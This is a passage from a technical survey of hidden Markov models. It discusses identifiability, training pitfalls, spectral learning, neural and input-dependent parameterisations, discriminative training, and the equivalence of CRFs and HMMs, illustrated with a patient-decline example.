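where δ is the smaller of p and q, ε is the size of 1 − p − q, and ζ is the distance between the emission rows. Near the limit, halving ε or ζ multiplies the data needed by sixteen. Earlier experiments had found that Baum-Welch behaved badly when the emission rows were close together. Abraham and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of information in the data, which no other algorithm could make up for.

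Models with many states and few symbols can be identifiable in principle but require too much data to learn in practice. *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (Sharan, Liang and colleagues, 2017) considers systems that move at random to one of many neighbouring states at each step and emit symbols from a small alphabet. It proves that for nearly all random choices of the emission table, the data needed to learn the tables even approximately grows faster than any power of the number of states. Other systems are much easier to learn. If 1,000 states form a ring that the system goes round in a fixed order, and each state always emits the same randomly chosen 0 or 1, a run of 20 symbols almost always reveals the system's position. The paper shows that a larger class of systems, with few possible moves from each state and few short loops, can be learned efficiently when the emission table is random.

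It can be hard to determine whether a particular HMM is identifiable. Most known criteria are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails them may still be identifiable. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, prove that the problem is in the class PSPACE, which means an algorithm can always decide it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, though it may take an extremely long time.

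Zubia and Jansen also prove that the problem is hard for restricted families of models. If the designer fixes some entries of the tables and leaves the others free, the problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution. If the same unknown can appear in several entries, it is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as confirming that a set of polynomial equations has no solution in real numbers. For the second proof, they add an artificial solution to the equations and build a family of HMMs in which one member represents that solution. Another member makes the same predictions exactly when the original equations have a solution. The problem remains hard when there are only two possible observations and when renamed copies don't count as different.

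Designers often fix entries, for example to rule out a move from dead to alive, so no quick test is likely to work for every such model. But Zubia and Jansen's results describe the worst case, and they leave open how hard it is to check generic identifiability, the property in the theorem of Allman and colleagues. The results also don't cover the search for the best tables, which can fail even when the model is identifiable.

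### Poor local optima

The likelihood of an HMM can have several peaks, and both training methods only increase it from their starting point, so they can stop at a lower one. Zhao and Poupart (2014) examined how serious this problem is in very small models in *A Sober Look at Spectral Learning*. In one model, the only unknown was the probability of staying in the same state, so they could compute the likelihood exactly for every value, and most of the curves had a single peak. In another, with four unknowns, Baum-Welch consistently found tables with a higher likelihood than the true ones as the data grew, and the runs differed less and less. Exceeding the likelihood of the true tables is a sign of overfitting, not of a search stuck on a low peak.

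Larger models are harder to train well. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues with 64 states and 128 symbols, the true tables had a loss of 1.368 on new data. Belief Net reached 1.569, while the best of five Baum-Welch runs reached 1.951. Chen and colleagues also found that Belief Net's results varied much less than Baum-Welch's over ten random starts. The two methods have almost the same objective, so most of the gap between them must come from how they search for a solution. Part of it may be unfinished training, because Baum-Welch stopped after 20 rounds.

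No efficient method is likely to succeed on every HMM. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) cites a proof that learning HMMs is hard in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even if the only goal is to predict sequences well. According to the paper, the models used in the proof don't resemble those in practical applications. Practitioners usually restart training from several random points or choose the starting values carefully, and some let a neural network compute the probabilities.

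### Recovery in two simulation studies

Researchers can check fitted tables against the truth only when they have generated the data themselves. Baucum and colleagues did this for their hidden Markov recurrent network in 27 settings, which combined 5, 10 or 20 latent states, a 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 chance of staying in the same state, and a 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9 chance that a test showed the true state. For each setting, they generated 100 sequences of length 60 and fitted them with both the network and Baum-Welch.

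The errors in the table below are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability must move, and how far, to turn an estimated row into the true one. The last line gives the log-likelihood of 100 new sequences, where higher is better.

| Average over 27 settings | Recurrent network | Baum-Welch | True tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0 |
| Emission error | 0.137 | 0.160 | 0 |
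| Log-likelihood of new data | −9,303 | −9,296 | −9,251 |

None of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant. This result agrees with the proof that the network computes the same likelihood as an HMM, but doesn't show that either method is accurate.

On average, both methods estimated the chance of staying in the same state to within 0.05. But they put the test's accuracy at about 0.8 whether the true value was 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. A doctor who read the emission table would conclude that the test was wrong about 20% of the time, when the true figure might be 40% or 10%. This is a reason to be cautious about the accuracy figures that Baucum and colleagues later estimated for a real memory test.

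Baucum and colleagues set the initial transition table by counting moves between consecutive observations, as if every observation showed the true state, and set the initial accuracy of the test to 0.95. Each state therefore starts out nearly always producing the observation with the same number, which settles how the states are numbered. Training also starts from the assumption that the test is almost perfect. That may have kept the estimates too high when the true accuracy was 0.6, but it can't explain why they fell below 0.9 when the true accuracy was 0.9.

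The error barely affected the model's predictions. The fitted and true tables differed in log-likelihood by less than 0.01 per observation. A researcher with real data, who can't look up the true tables, would see a model that predicts nearly as well as possible and have almost no warning of the error.

Chen and colleagues tested recovery in a much larger model. They generated data from an HMM with 64 states and 128 symbols and fitted models with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 states, as if they didn't know the true number. The loss on new data was lowest when the model had at least 64 states.

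Chen and colleagues compared the transition tables by their eigenvalues, which measure how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. The patient table has eigenvalues 1 and 0.7. If two doctors disagree about the chance that a patient is stable and see no new test results, their disagreement shrinks to 0.7 of its size every month. Renaming the states doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the tables could be compared without first matching their states. With 256 states, both Belief Net and Baum-Welch reproduced the sizes of the 64 true eigenvalues, and the surplus eigenvalues were much smaller. With 64 states or fewer, the learned eigenvalues deviated from the true ones.

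Matching eigenvalues are weak evidence that two transition tables match. A table with rows (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85) also has eigenvalues 1 and 0.7, but its monthly risk of decline is 0.15 instead of 0.1.

To compare the emission tables, Chen and colleagues had to decide which learned rows to match with which true rows. They used optimal transport, which spreads the same total weight equally over the rows of each table, then matches the weight in one table to the weight in the other so that the average difference between matched rows is as small as possible. Belief Net's emission rows were closer to the true ones than Baum-Welch's at almost every model size.

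These comparisons treat the two tables separately, so they don't check whether a learned state that emits the right symbols also moves to the right next states. With 64 states, Belief Net's loss was still 0.2 above that of the true tables, so it had not fully recovered them. The data were also favourable, because the transition table was 90% a ring, like the easy example of Sharan and colleagues, and 10% random. Chen and colleagues report that Belief Net recovers parameters even when states outnumber symbols, but for that case, with 64 states and 32 symbols, they give only its loss, 0.830 against 0.737 for the true tables.

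### Spectral learning

Spectral learning avoids local optima by not searching at all. The algorithm of Hsu and colleagues counts how often each symbol, each pair and each triple of consecutive symbols occurs, and computes a model directly from these frequencies. For the first two tests in the patient model, the probabilities of the pairs are:

| | Second test normal | Second test abnormal |
|---|---|---|
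| First test normal | 0.630 | 0.150 |
| First test abnormal | 0.126 | 0.094 |

If there were only one latent state, the two results would be independent and the second row would be a multiple of the first. It isn't, so there must be at least two states. In general, the rank of the pair table (the number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed the number of latent states. The algorithm uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table, to keep as many patterns as there are states. It then uses the triples to compute a small matrix Bₓ for each symbol x. The probability of a sequence is the product of a starting vector, the matrices of its symbols in order, and a final vector.

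With exact frequencies, each of these matrices has the form

Bₓ = M Aₓ M⁻¹

where Aₓ combines the transition table with the emission probabilities of x, and M is an invertible matrix that depends on the unknown emission table. When one multiplies the matrices for a sequence, each M⁻¹ cancels the M next to it, so the predictions are correct. But the entries of Bₓ are mixtures of the HMM's numbers and are not probabilities. Hsu and colleagues describe how to recover the transition and emission tables in an extra step, but they consider it generally unstable.

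Their guarantee also concerns predictions. Suppose every state has some chance of being the first, and no state's row in the emission or transition table is a combination of the other states' rows in the same table. Then, with enough data, the total error in the estimated probabilities of all sequences of a given length will, with high probability, be below any chosen limit. The amount of data needed is polynomial in the sequence length and the number of states, but it grows quickly as the states become harder to tell apart.

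The condition on the emission rows fails whenever there are more states than symbols. With two possible test results, the pair table always has two rows, so it can't reveal a third state. The spectral method failed for the same reason in Chen and colleagues' experiment with 64 states and 32 symbols. Hsu and colleagues point out that treating several consecutive symbols as one can relax the condition, and Sharan and colleagues base their positive results on longer runs of this kind. But the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length.

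A spectral model can output negative probabilities even where the guarantee holds. The guarantee limits the size of the error, so a sequence with a true probability of 0.001 and an error of 0.01 may get an estimate of −0.009. Zhao and Poupart found that this happened frequently in simulated HMMs with 4 and 50 states, though less often with more data or a better choice of the number of states. Chen and colleagues replaced each negative value with the smallest positive one and rescaled the rest. Zhao and Poupart suspect that forcing the underlying tables to be non-negative during the calculation would make the problem NP-hard, which would remove the method's main advantage.

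In one comparison, spectral learning beat Baum-Welch on a small model, given enough data and the right number of states, but lost to it on a large one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with 64 states and 128 symbols, spectral learning had a loss of 1.624, which was better than Baum-Welch's but worse than Belief Net's. Spectral learning can therefore predict well, but it doesn't directly give probabilities such as the monthly risk of decline.

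### When no HMM produced the data

Real patients, texts and animals don't follow an HMM exactly. Douc and Moulines (2012), in *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimation in misspecified hidden Markov models*, write that in applications "misspecified models are the rule". They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimates still approach the tables of the HMM closest to the real process as the data grow. The closest HMM is the one with the lowest average prediction loss. If several are equally close, the estimates approach that set but may not settle on one of them.

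The closest HMM may contain probabilities that are wrong for every patient. Suppose that declining patients have a 0.3 chance of recovery in their first month of decline and 0.1 in every later month. Declines then last eight months on average, and each ends in one recovery, so even if doctors could observe the states, the best single recovery probability would be 1/8, or 0.125. That is far too low for patients in their first month of decline and slightly too high for those in later months. More data would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for both groups.

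Hsu and colleagues show that spectral learning tolerates small departures from an HMM, because the distance between the data and the nearest suitable HMM is only added to its error. Text is a large departure, and when Chen and colleagues applied the method to the Federalist Papers, a set of eighteenth-century political essays, it found no valid solution with 64 states. It did best with only two states, but still predicted worse than every other method they tried.

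A designer can often improve the fit by adding states. With a third state, the patient model could separate recent from long-standing decline and represent both recovery rates exactly, but the patients would still have only two conditions. Biologists face this problem when they fit HMMs to animal tracks and interpret the states as types of behaviour, such as exploring or staying in one area. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) reports that overestimating the number of states is particularly common in this field. The usual criteria for choosing the number, AIC and BIC, reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) finds that they often select the wrong number when the model's assumptions are false. It proposes a different penalty, which selected the correct number more often in such cases, and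 applies it to narwhal movements.

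## Can another network supply the probabilities?

Adding states can improve the fit of an HMM, but the transition table grows with the square of the number of states. A model with 16,384 latent states has 268 million transition probabilities, far too many to estimate individually from a million words of text. Instead of storing every probability, a designer can use a neural network to compute them from a smaller set of weights. Those weights are opaque, but the network's outputs are still the transition and emission probabilities of an HMM.

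Chiu and Rush (2020), in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, call this a neural parameterisation, and they call the practice of storing each probability a scalar one. How much a reader can inspect depends on whether the computed tables stay the same for every input:

| Design | What training adjusts | What a reader can print |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tables | The probabilities or their logits | The model's tables |
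| Computed tables | A network that produces one set of tables | The same tables, after running the network once |
| Input-dependent tables | A network that produces new tables for each input | The tables for one chosen input |

Unlike Belief Net and the hidden Markov recurrent network, which store their probability tables, the networks in this section compute theirs, again with a softmax over each row.

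### What happens to the weights

The patient's transition table shows how a weight loses its separate meaning. Give each state one number u for leaving it and one number v for entering it, and let the logit for moving from state i to state j be uᵢ × vⱼ:

| | u (leaving) | v (entering) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 2.20 | 1 |
| Declining | −1.39 | 0 |

The softmax turns the logits for a stable patient, 2.20 and 0, into 0.9 and 0.1. It turns those for a declining patient, −1.39 and 0, into 0.2 and 0.8, which completes the original table. If the v of "stable" rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance of staying stable rises to 0.964 and the chance of recovery falls to 0.111. That v affects both rows, so it is not the probability of any one event. Doubling both v's and halving both u's would leave the table unchanged.

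Sharing also changes how the model learns, because backpropagation now passes the gradient for each logit on to the u's and v's. For the patient with a normal test followed by an abnormal one, a gradient step of size 0.1 on stored logits raises the monthly risk of decline from 0.1 to 0.105 and lowers the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.199. With shared numbers, the same step raises the risk of decline to 0.125 and also raises the chance of recovery, to 0.223, although the tests were slight evidence against recovery. The chance of recovery rises because the evidence about stable patients was stronger and changed the v's that both rows use.

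This is a nuisance with two states, but it can help with thousands, because the model can apply what it has learned about other states to those with little data.

### One set of tables for every input

Tran, Bisk and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models*, used computed tables to sort the words of unlabelled newspaper text into 45 classes, which ideally correspond to parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. Each class is a latent state. The network has an embedding, a learned list of numbers, for every state and every word. The probability that state k emits word w is

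bₖ(w) ∝ exp(sₖ · e(w) + c(w))

where sₖ is computed from the state's embedding, e(w) is the word's embedding and c(w) is an adjustable constant. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ∝ means that each value is then divided by the sum over all words. For the transition table, one layer turns a single list of numbers into 45 × 45 = 2,025 logits. If the list has 512 entries, the size Tran and colleagues chose for their hidden layers, the layer needs more than a million weights to produce 2,025 probabilities.

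Replacing the stored tables in this way made little difference. On a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with linguists' labels, the network scored 54.2 and an ordinary HMM 53.3. Tran and colleagues treat the similarity as a sanity check, because the two models make the same assumptions and maximise the same likelihood. The score rose to 66.1 when a second network computed each word's embedding from its spelling, which a stored table can't use. What the model learned about one word could then apply to others with the same ending. The emission table is still the same for every sentence, so a reader can print it and see each state's most probable words.

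Chiu and Rush had a different aim, which was to predict text with very large HMMs. They pass each state's embedding through a small network that produces three lists of numbers: lᵢ for leaving state i, nᵢ for entering it and mᵢ for emitting words from it. The tables are then

aᵢⱼ ∝ exp(lᵢ · nⱼ)

bⱼ(w) ∝ exp(mⱼ · e(w))

The first line has the same structure as the patient example, but with longer lists. Chiu and Rush also divide the states into groups and let only one group emit each word. With 16,384 states in 128 groups, each observed word leaves 128 possible states, so the forward recursion covers 16,384 transitions per word instead of 268 million.

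They trained this model both ways on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with 929,000 training words, to isolate the effect of the network. The table gives the perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per word. A perplexity of 134 means the model gave the words that occurred an average probability of 1/134 (as a geometric mean), so lower is better.

| | Parameters | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on validation text |
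|---|---|---|---|
| Computed tables | 7.2 million | 115 | 134 |
| Stored tables | 423 million | 119 | 169 |

The two versions fitted the training text about equally well, but the computed tables predicted new text much better. The stored version has about 450 parameters for every word of training text. The expected transition counts can't total more than the number of words, so the average transition has an expected count of about 0.003. With so little evidence, a separately stored probability mostly reflects chance.

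Running the network raised the time per batch of text from 14 to 40 milliseconds, but Chiu and Rush point out that one can compute the tables once after training and keep them. The 268 million transition probabilities are too many to read, but a reader can look up the most likely words and next states for any state, exactly as if the tables had been stored. A standard recurrent network still predicted the same text better.

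### How much of the gain is neural?

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optimizing Hidden Markov Language Models*, tested whether the gain depends on neural computation at all. They trained HMMs with 512 states on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They then removed parts of Chiu and Rush's network to see which ones mattered:

| Source of the logits | Test perplexity |
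|---|---|
| Each logit stored separately | 540 |
| Chiu and Rush's network | 357 |
| Dot products of stored lists, three lists per state | 348 |
| Dot products of stored lists, one list per state | 711 |

The version that reached 348 has no hidden layers, and its only nonlinear function is the softmax. It is a low-rank factorisation, meaning it builds a large table of logits by multiplying two narrower ones. The version with one list per state failed because it forces the logit for moving from i to j to equal the logit for moving from j to i. That is a poor assumption for English, where "the" often comes before a noun and rarely after one.

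Most of the gain came from factorising the emission table. In a separate set of runs, the ordinary HMM had a perplexity of 607. Factorising only the emission table lowered it to 345, and factorising all the tables lowered it to 337. Factorising only the initial and transition tables raised it to 865.

These results also show that ordinary training can miss much better tables. Any table that a factorisation produces could also be stored directly, so the model that ended at 540 could have represented the tables that scored 348, but gradient descent didn't find them in its single pass through the data. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick report that each model's perplexity was nearly the same on the training text. In Chiu and Rush's experiment, which had far more parameters and far less text, the two versions fitted the training data equally well and differed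 only on new text. Sharing weights therefore seems to limit overfitting when data are scarce and to make good tables easier to find when data are plentiful.

Making the network bigger improved perplexity only up to about 4 million parameters, a quarter of the 16.6 million entries in the transition and emission tables.

### Starting from a language model

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also studied a way to choose better starting values, latent variable distillation, which borrows structure from a language model that somebody has already trained. It has three steps:

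1. Run the language model over some text and record its internal representation of each token in context. Sort these representations into as many clusters as the HMM has states, and treat each token's cluster as its latent state.
2. Train the HMM on the tokens and these labels together. Since the states are now given, this amounts to matching how often each state follows another and how often it emits each token.
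3. Drop the labels and train on the tokens alone, as usual.

The second step needed only about 5 million tokens to have its full effect, and continuing it throughout training gave worse results than leaving it out. A seven-billion-parameter language model was no better as a teacher than one a seventh of its size, and even a network with random weights helped somewhat. So the benefit can't come mainly from what the language model has learned about language. Even a random network gives similar representations to similar inputs, which may be enough to make the states differ usefully from the start.

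The two techniques work well together. When a large transformer computed the HMM's tables, distillation lowered the perplexity from 365 to 317. Distillation also made repeated runs agree more closely, which using a network alone did not do. The clusters provide a first guess at what each state represents, but the third step can change the states, so the final emission table is a better guide.

### Tables that change with the input

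A single transition table gives every patient the same monthly risk. Statisticians have long avoided this by letting the transition probabilities depend on other measurements, and *Fast and scalable inference in hidden Markov models with Gaussian fields* (2026) gives them a time index for this reason. Suppose the logit for a stable patient starting to decline is −2.20 at age 60 and rises by 0.05 each year, while the logit for staying stable is 0. The monthly risk of decline is then 0.1 at 60, 0.155 at 70 and 0.232 at 80.

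The model gives a different table for each age, so a doctor can print the one for 80-year-olds and check it against their records. The weight of 0.05 also has a clear meaning, because each additional year of age multiplies the odds of decline by about 1.05. If several hidden layers computed the logit from age, blood pressure and past treatment, no single weight would have such a meaning. The doctor could still print the table for any one patient, but would have to compare the tables of many patients to find out how age affects the probabilities.

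The input-output HMM made this design into a recurrent network in 1994. Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, give every latent state its own subnetwork, which receives the current input and outputs the probabilities of moving from that state. If ζₜ(i) is the probability of state i at step t and uₜ is the input, then

ζₜ(i) = Σⱼ ζₜ₋₁(j) aⱼᵢ(uₜ)

This is the forward recursion without its emission step, because the input acts by changing the transition table. A second set of subnetworks predicts the output from each state.

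When there are only a few possible inputs, a reader can print every table. Bengio and Frasconi tested the network on seven artificial grammars, each a rule that accepts some strings of 0s and 1s and rejects the others. Such a model has two transition tables, one for each symbol. In most of the runs that labelled all the training strings correctly, the transition probabilities approached 0 or 1, so each symbol led from each state to one definite next state. A reader could then see the rule in the tables. For four of the grammars, the trained networks behaved exactly like the smallest machine that implements the rule, and they classified all 8,191 test strings correctly. But for two of those four, only 2 runs in 20 had labelled all the training strings correctly.

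A companion paper, *Diffusion of Credit in Markovian Models*, gives memory as another reason to let the table change. Under a fixed table, the influence of the starting state usually fades. In the patient model, only about 1% of it is left after a year. To avoid any loss, the table would have to contain only 0s and 1s and send no two states to the same next state, but such a table, if fixed, can only repeat the same cycles. In one experiment on sequences with long-range dependencies, HMMs with the right number of states and nearly all transitions allowed reached a good solution in only 1 of 160 runs.

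Input-dependent tables can avoid the loss and still do something useful. Suppose a 1 always swaps two states and a 0 always leaves them unchanged. After any number of steps, the state still shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and both tables are easy to read.

A designer can also let the input affect only some of the probabilities. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) describes a model from neuroscience in which the transition table is fixed. The input affects only the outputs, through a short list of weights for each state, so a reader can print both the table and the weights.

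In speech recognition, *End-to-End Training of a Neural HMM with Label and Transition Probabilities* compares two ways to supply the transition probabilities. One version stores 250 constant probabilities of moving on to the next segment of speech. A constant of 0.2 means that a segment lasts five time steps on average. The other version uses a network of 6.6 million parameters to compute the probabilities from the recording. The expected length of a segment can then differ at every time step, and a reader can print the probabilities only for a particular recording.

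### When the input is everything so far

The tables become much less informative when they depend on the whole history. Tran and colleagues built a version of their tagging model in which an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads all the preceding words and produces a new transition table for each step. The agreement score rose from 54.2 to 60.4, and to 71.7 when the model also used spelling. But as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the next state no longer depends only on the current one. Much of the information about the past can now be stored in the LSTM's opaque activations, and the table for the fifth word of one sentence may not apply to any other sentence.

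The emission table in this model is still fixed, so state 12 favours the same words throughout. In some recent networks, the emission table varies too. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2025) uses small HMMs to speed up language models that write one byte, roughly one letter, at a time. Predicting several bytes at once is faster, but predicting them independently can mix two good answers. Asked for a capital of South Africa, a model that gives "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" similar probabilities might write "Cretoria". In one of the paper's designs, the language model therefore outputs the probabilities of an HMM over the next few bytes, whose latent states make the letters depend on one another.

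This HMM has new transition and emission probabilities for every context, and a separate transition table for each position. The probabilities are valid, so one can use them to compute the exact chance of any continuation in the window of up to 16 bytes. But nothing in the design makes state 3 in one context correspond to state 3 in the next, so the states have no lasting identity that a reader could name.

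Another option is to keep the tables fixed and let the opaque network supply only the belief state. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary HMM made almost the same predictions for a sentence about firing a coach as for one about firing an employee. In their hybrid, a transformer reads the text so far and outputs a probability for each latent state, and one shared HMM uses these to forecast the rest. This reduced the perplexity of the continuations by roughly 10 to 15% compared with standard HMMs.

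The tables are fixed for speed. If the text has to contain a certain word, fixed tables make it possible to compute the chance of this from each latent state in advance and reuse the results at every step. With a new HMM for each context, the calculation would have to be repeated every time, and the total computation would grow with the square of the text's length. Fixed tables also let a reader inspect what each state predicts, though the transformer's reasons for choosing a state remain hidden.

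A similar division appears in the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an internal representation of future data, such as video frames, rather than the data itself. Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, matches its parts to those of an HMM. An encoder network supplies the belief state, a predictor acts as the transition table, and an optional decoder acts as the emission table. In the simplest version, the latent state is one of a fixed number of categories and the predictor is a single transition table A, so a forecast h steps ahead multiplies the belief state by A a total of h times. In a more flexible version, a network computes a new table at each step from side information, such as an action or the time elapsed. The forecast then multiplies the belief state by each table in order, so a treatment given this month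 can have a different effect from the same treatment given next month.

The match is exact only under further conditions. One is that the encoder's output equals the belief state implied by the transition and emission probabilities, which ordinary JEPA training doesn't guarantee. Huang's main experiments use synthetic data and fixed tables, so they don't test the input-dependent version. With four latent states and clear observations, training on representations alone produced a transition table with a relative error of 1.9%. Adding the likelihood of the observations and training the encoder to match the exact belief state reduced the error to 1.0%. When the observations were ambiguous, training on representations alone gave an error of 9%.

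Huang also warns that being able to read a transition table isn't enough to know what the states mean. In an HMM, the emission table provides the first clue. A JEPA without a decoder has no such table, so a reader has to run the encoder on real data and see which observations it assigns to each state.

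## What makes weights stop being probabilities?

A network with opaque weights can still compute a valid transition table, but some changes made to improve prediction affect the table itself. A designer may train the model to give correct labels rather than to describe the data, drop the rule that each row sums to one, or let observations act directly on the latent state. After such a change, the table's entries may no longer be transition probabilities, even if they are still called that.

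### Training for correct labels

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters to make the observed data probable, while discriminative training adjusts them to make the correct labels probable, given the data. If the assumed model is right and the data are unlimited, the true parameters are optimal by both criteria. But Bridle pointed out that in most real applications nobody knows the form of the true distribution. Likelihood training may then be a bad way to build a classifier, which needs only the relative probabilities of the classes.

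He demonstrated this on ten classes of vowel. Each example is two numbers derived from formants, the resonant frequencies of the voice. In the model, the examples of each vowel form a circular cloud around a mean, and all ten clouds have the same size. To classify a new example, the model applies a softmax to minus the squared distances from the ten means. Likelihood training places each mean at the average of its class, which classified 68% of new examples correctly. Discriminative training moved the means away from those averages and raised the accuracy to 78%.

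The means move because the examples no longer have equal influence. Likelihood training weights every example equally, so the mean of each class is the average of its examples. Discriminative training, as in the Alphanet, gives an example more weight the lower the probability that the model assigned to the correct vowel. The example pulls that vowel's mean towards itself and pushes the other means away. An example whose correct vowel already has a probability of 0.99 has almost no effect, so the means depend mostly on examples that are easy to confuse.

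A blood test shows how far the means can move. Suppose that readings average 10 in stable patients and 14 in declining ones, that both groups are equally common, and that both have a standard deviation of 2. The model wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 1, and training can adjust only the two means:

| | Mean, stable | Mean, declining | Chance of decline at a reading of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
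| Truth | 10 | 14 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood training | 10 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Discriminative training | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.73 |

Likelihood training finds the right averages but makes the model overconfident, because the model's standard deviation is too small and its two groups overlap less than the real ones. Discriminative training compensates by moving the means closer together, and the model then gives the right probability at every reading. But a doctor who took the new means, 11.5 and 12.5, for the groups' averages would think the groups differed by one point instead of four. Bridle notes that this can happen whenever two classes have normal distributions with the same spread.

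In this example, both versions put the cutoff between the groups at 12, so only the probabilities improve. Accuracy can also improve when the groups differ in spread. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for stable patients and 2 for declining ones, a cutoff of 12 misses 16% of the declining patients. A cutoff of 11.1 misses 7% and wrongly flags about 1% of the stable ones. The model's cutoff is always halfway between its two means, so it can reach 11.1 only if at least one mean moves away from its group's average.

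Discriminative training also helps HMMs. Riis and Krogh (1997), in *Hidden Neural Networks*, trained recognisers to divide recorded sentences into vowels, consonants, nasals, liquids and silence. An HMM had an accuracy of 76.1% after likelihood training and 81.3% after discriminative training. Discriminative training gave only 79.0% when it used hand-set labels for every hundredth of a second. They attribute the lower accuracy to labelling mistakes, because examples whose labels are improbable under the model dominate discriminative training, and many of those labels may be wrong.

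### Hidden neural networks

Riis and Krogh then replaced some of the HMM's probabilities with the outputs of small neural networks. In their design, the hidden neural network, each latent state can have a match network, which scores how well the present sound fits the state, and a transition network, which scores each possible next state. Both can also take neighbouring sounds as input. The scores are positive, but those for leaving a state need not sum to one, so the follow-up paper *Hidden neural networks* (Riis, 1998) puts "probabilities" in quotation marks.

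The HMM's requirement that each row sum to one is local normalisation. The hidden neural network uses global normalisation instead, which makes only the probabilities of whole sequences sum to one. The score of a path through the states is the product of the match and transition scores along it. If R(x) is the total score of all paths for a recording x, and R(x, y) is the total for the paths that agree with a sequence of labels y, then

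P(y | x) = R(x, y) / R(x)

The forward recursion computes both totals, and their ratio, P(y | x), is a valid probability for any positive scores. But the scale of the scores is arbitrary, because halving every transition score shrinks both totals by the same factor and leaves P(y | x) unchanged.

Dropping local normalisation can help because it lets the network lower the total score of a path that doesn't fit the recording. Riis tested a model with three states per class and only transition networks, so the recording could affect a path only through its transitions. Suppose a path has entered the consonant states by mistake and the next sounds clearly belong to a vowel. At first, the path can only stay in its state or move to another consonant state. A softmax makes these two scores sum to one, so the total score of the path's continuations doesn't fall, however little the recording sounds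 like a consonant. Without the softmax, both scores can be 0.05, and the total falls to 0.1 after one step and 0.01 after two.

With the softmax, accuracy was significantly lower than the 83.8% of a similar model with match networks and ordinary transition probabilities. Without it, accuracy rose to 83.7%. An ordinary HMM doesn't have this problem, because a low emission probability can also make every continuation of a path less likely. When Riis used only one state per class, accuracy was 81.6% with or without the softmax. His best model reached 84.4% and used transition networks only for transitions between classes of sound.

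Although the scores aren't probabilities, the final outputs can be very accurate probabilities. Riis and Krogh's best hidden neural network had an accuracy of 84.0%. It gave its chosen label a probability of at least 0.9 for more than half of all time steps, and over 95% of those labels were correct. Across the whole range, the average probability matched the observed accuracy almost perfectly.

### Conditional random fields

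The conditional random field, or CRF, takes global normalisation further by assigning no probability to the observations at all. In a basic linear-chain CRF, any real number can serve as the score V(i, j) for moving from state i to state j, or as the score U(j, o) for being in state j when the observation is o. The probability of a sequence of states s, given the observations, is

P(s₁ … s_T | o₁ … o_T) = exp(Σ V(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) + Σ U(sₜ, oₜ)) / Z

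where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible sequences of states. In applications such as tagging words, the states are the labels that the model has to predict, and people supply the correct ones for training.

Any HMM without zeros in its tables can be written as a CRF by using the logarithms of its probabilities as scores. Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2021), in *On Equivalence Between Linear-Chain Conditional Random Fields and Hidden Markov Chains*, prove the converse: for every basic linear-chain CRF, there is an HMM that gives the same probabilities to the states. The proof constructs it:

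1. For each state j, add up exp(U(j, o)) over all possible observations o and call the sum ψ(j). Dividing each term by ψ(j) gives a row that sums to one, which becomes the emission row.
2. To make up for this division, multiply each transition score into j by ψ(j). The new score is φ(i, j) = exp(V(i, j)) × ψ(j).
3. Work backwards from the last step T. Set β_T(i) = 1 for every state, and then βₜ(i) = Σⱼ φ(i, j) βₜ₊₁(j). This is the total score of all the ways to continue from state i.
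4. Set the probability of moving from i to j at step t to φ(i, j) βₜ₊₁(j) / βₜ(i). These sum to one over j, because βₜ(i) is defined as the sum of the numerators. Make the initial probabilities proportional to ψ(i) β₁(i).
5. Multiply the probabilities along any sequence of states. Each β in a denominator cancels the same β in the numerator before it. What remains is the CRF's own score, divided by a constant that is the same for every sequence. Given the observations, the two models therefore agree on the probability of every sequence of states.

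Azeraf and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model are "just differently parametrized". Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2023) add in a longer version of the argument, *Linear chain conditional random fields, hidden Markov models, and related classifiers*, that language researchers did not always need to abandon HMMs for CRFs. The proof also means that someone who wants to read the weights can turn arbitrary scores back into probabilities after training. Whether these are the right probabilities depends on how the scores differ from the original tables.

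In the patient model, doubling both emission entries for declining patients, to 0.6 and 1.4, and halving every initial or transition entry that leads into decline keeps the score of every possible history the same, so no prediction changes. But the entry for the monthly risk of decline becomes 0.05 instead of 0.1, and 1.4 can't be a probability. The construction fully reverses these changes. Its first step restores the emission row to 0.3 and 0.7, and its second restores the risk to 0.1.

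Suppose instead that someone triples the scores for an abnormal test in both states. For a given set of test results, every possible history gains the same factor, which cancels when the model divides by Z. The probabilities of the states are again unchanged, but for two monthly tests the construction now produces a different HMM:

| | Original HMM | HMM from the rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stable in the first month | 0.8 | 0.55 |
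| Stable patient starts to decline | 0.1 | 0.182 |
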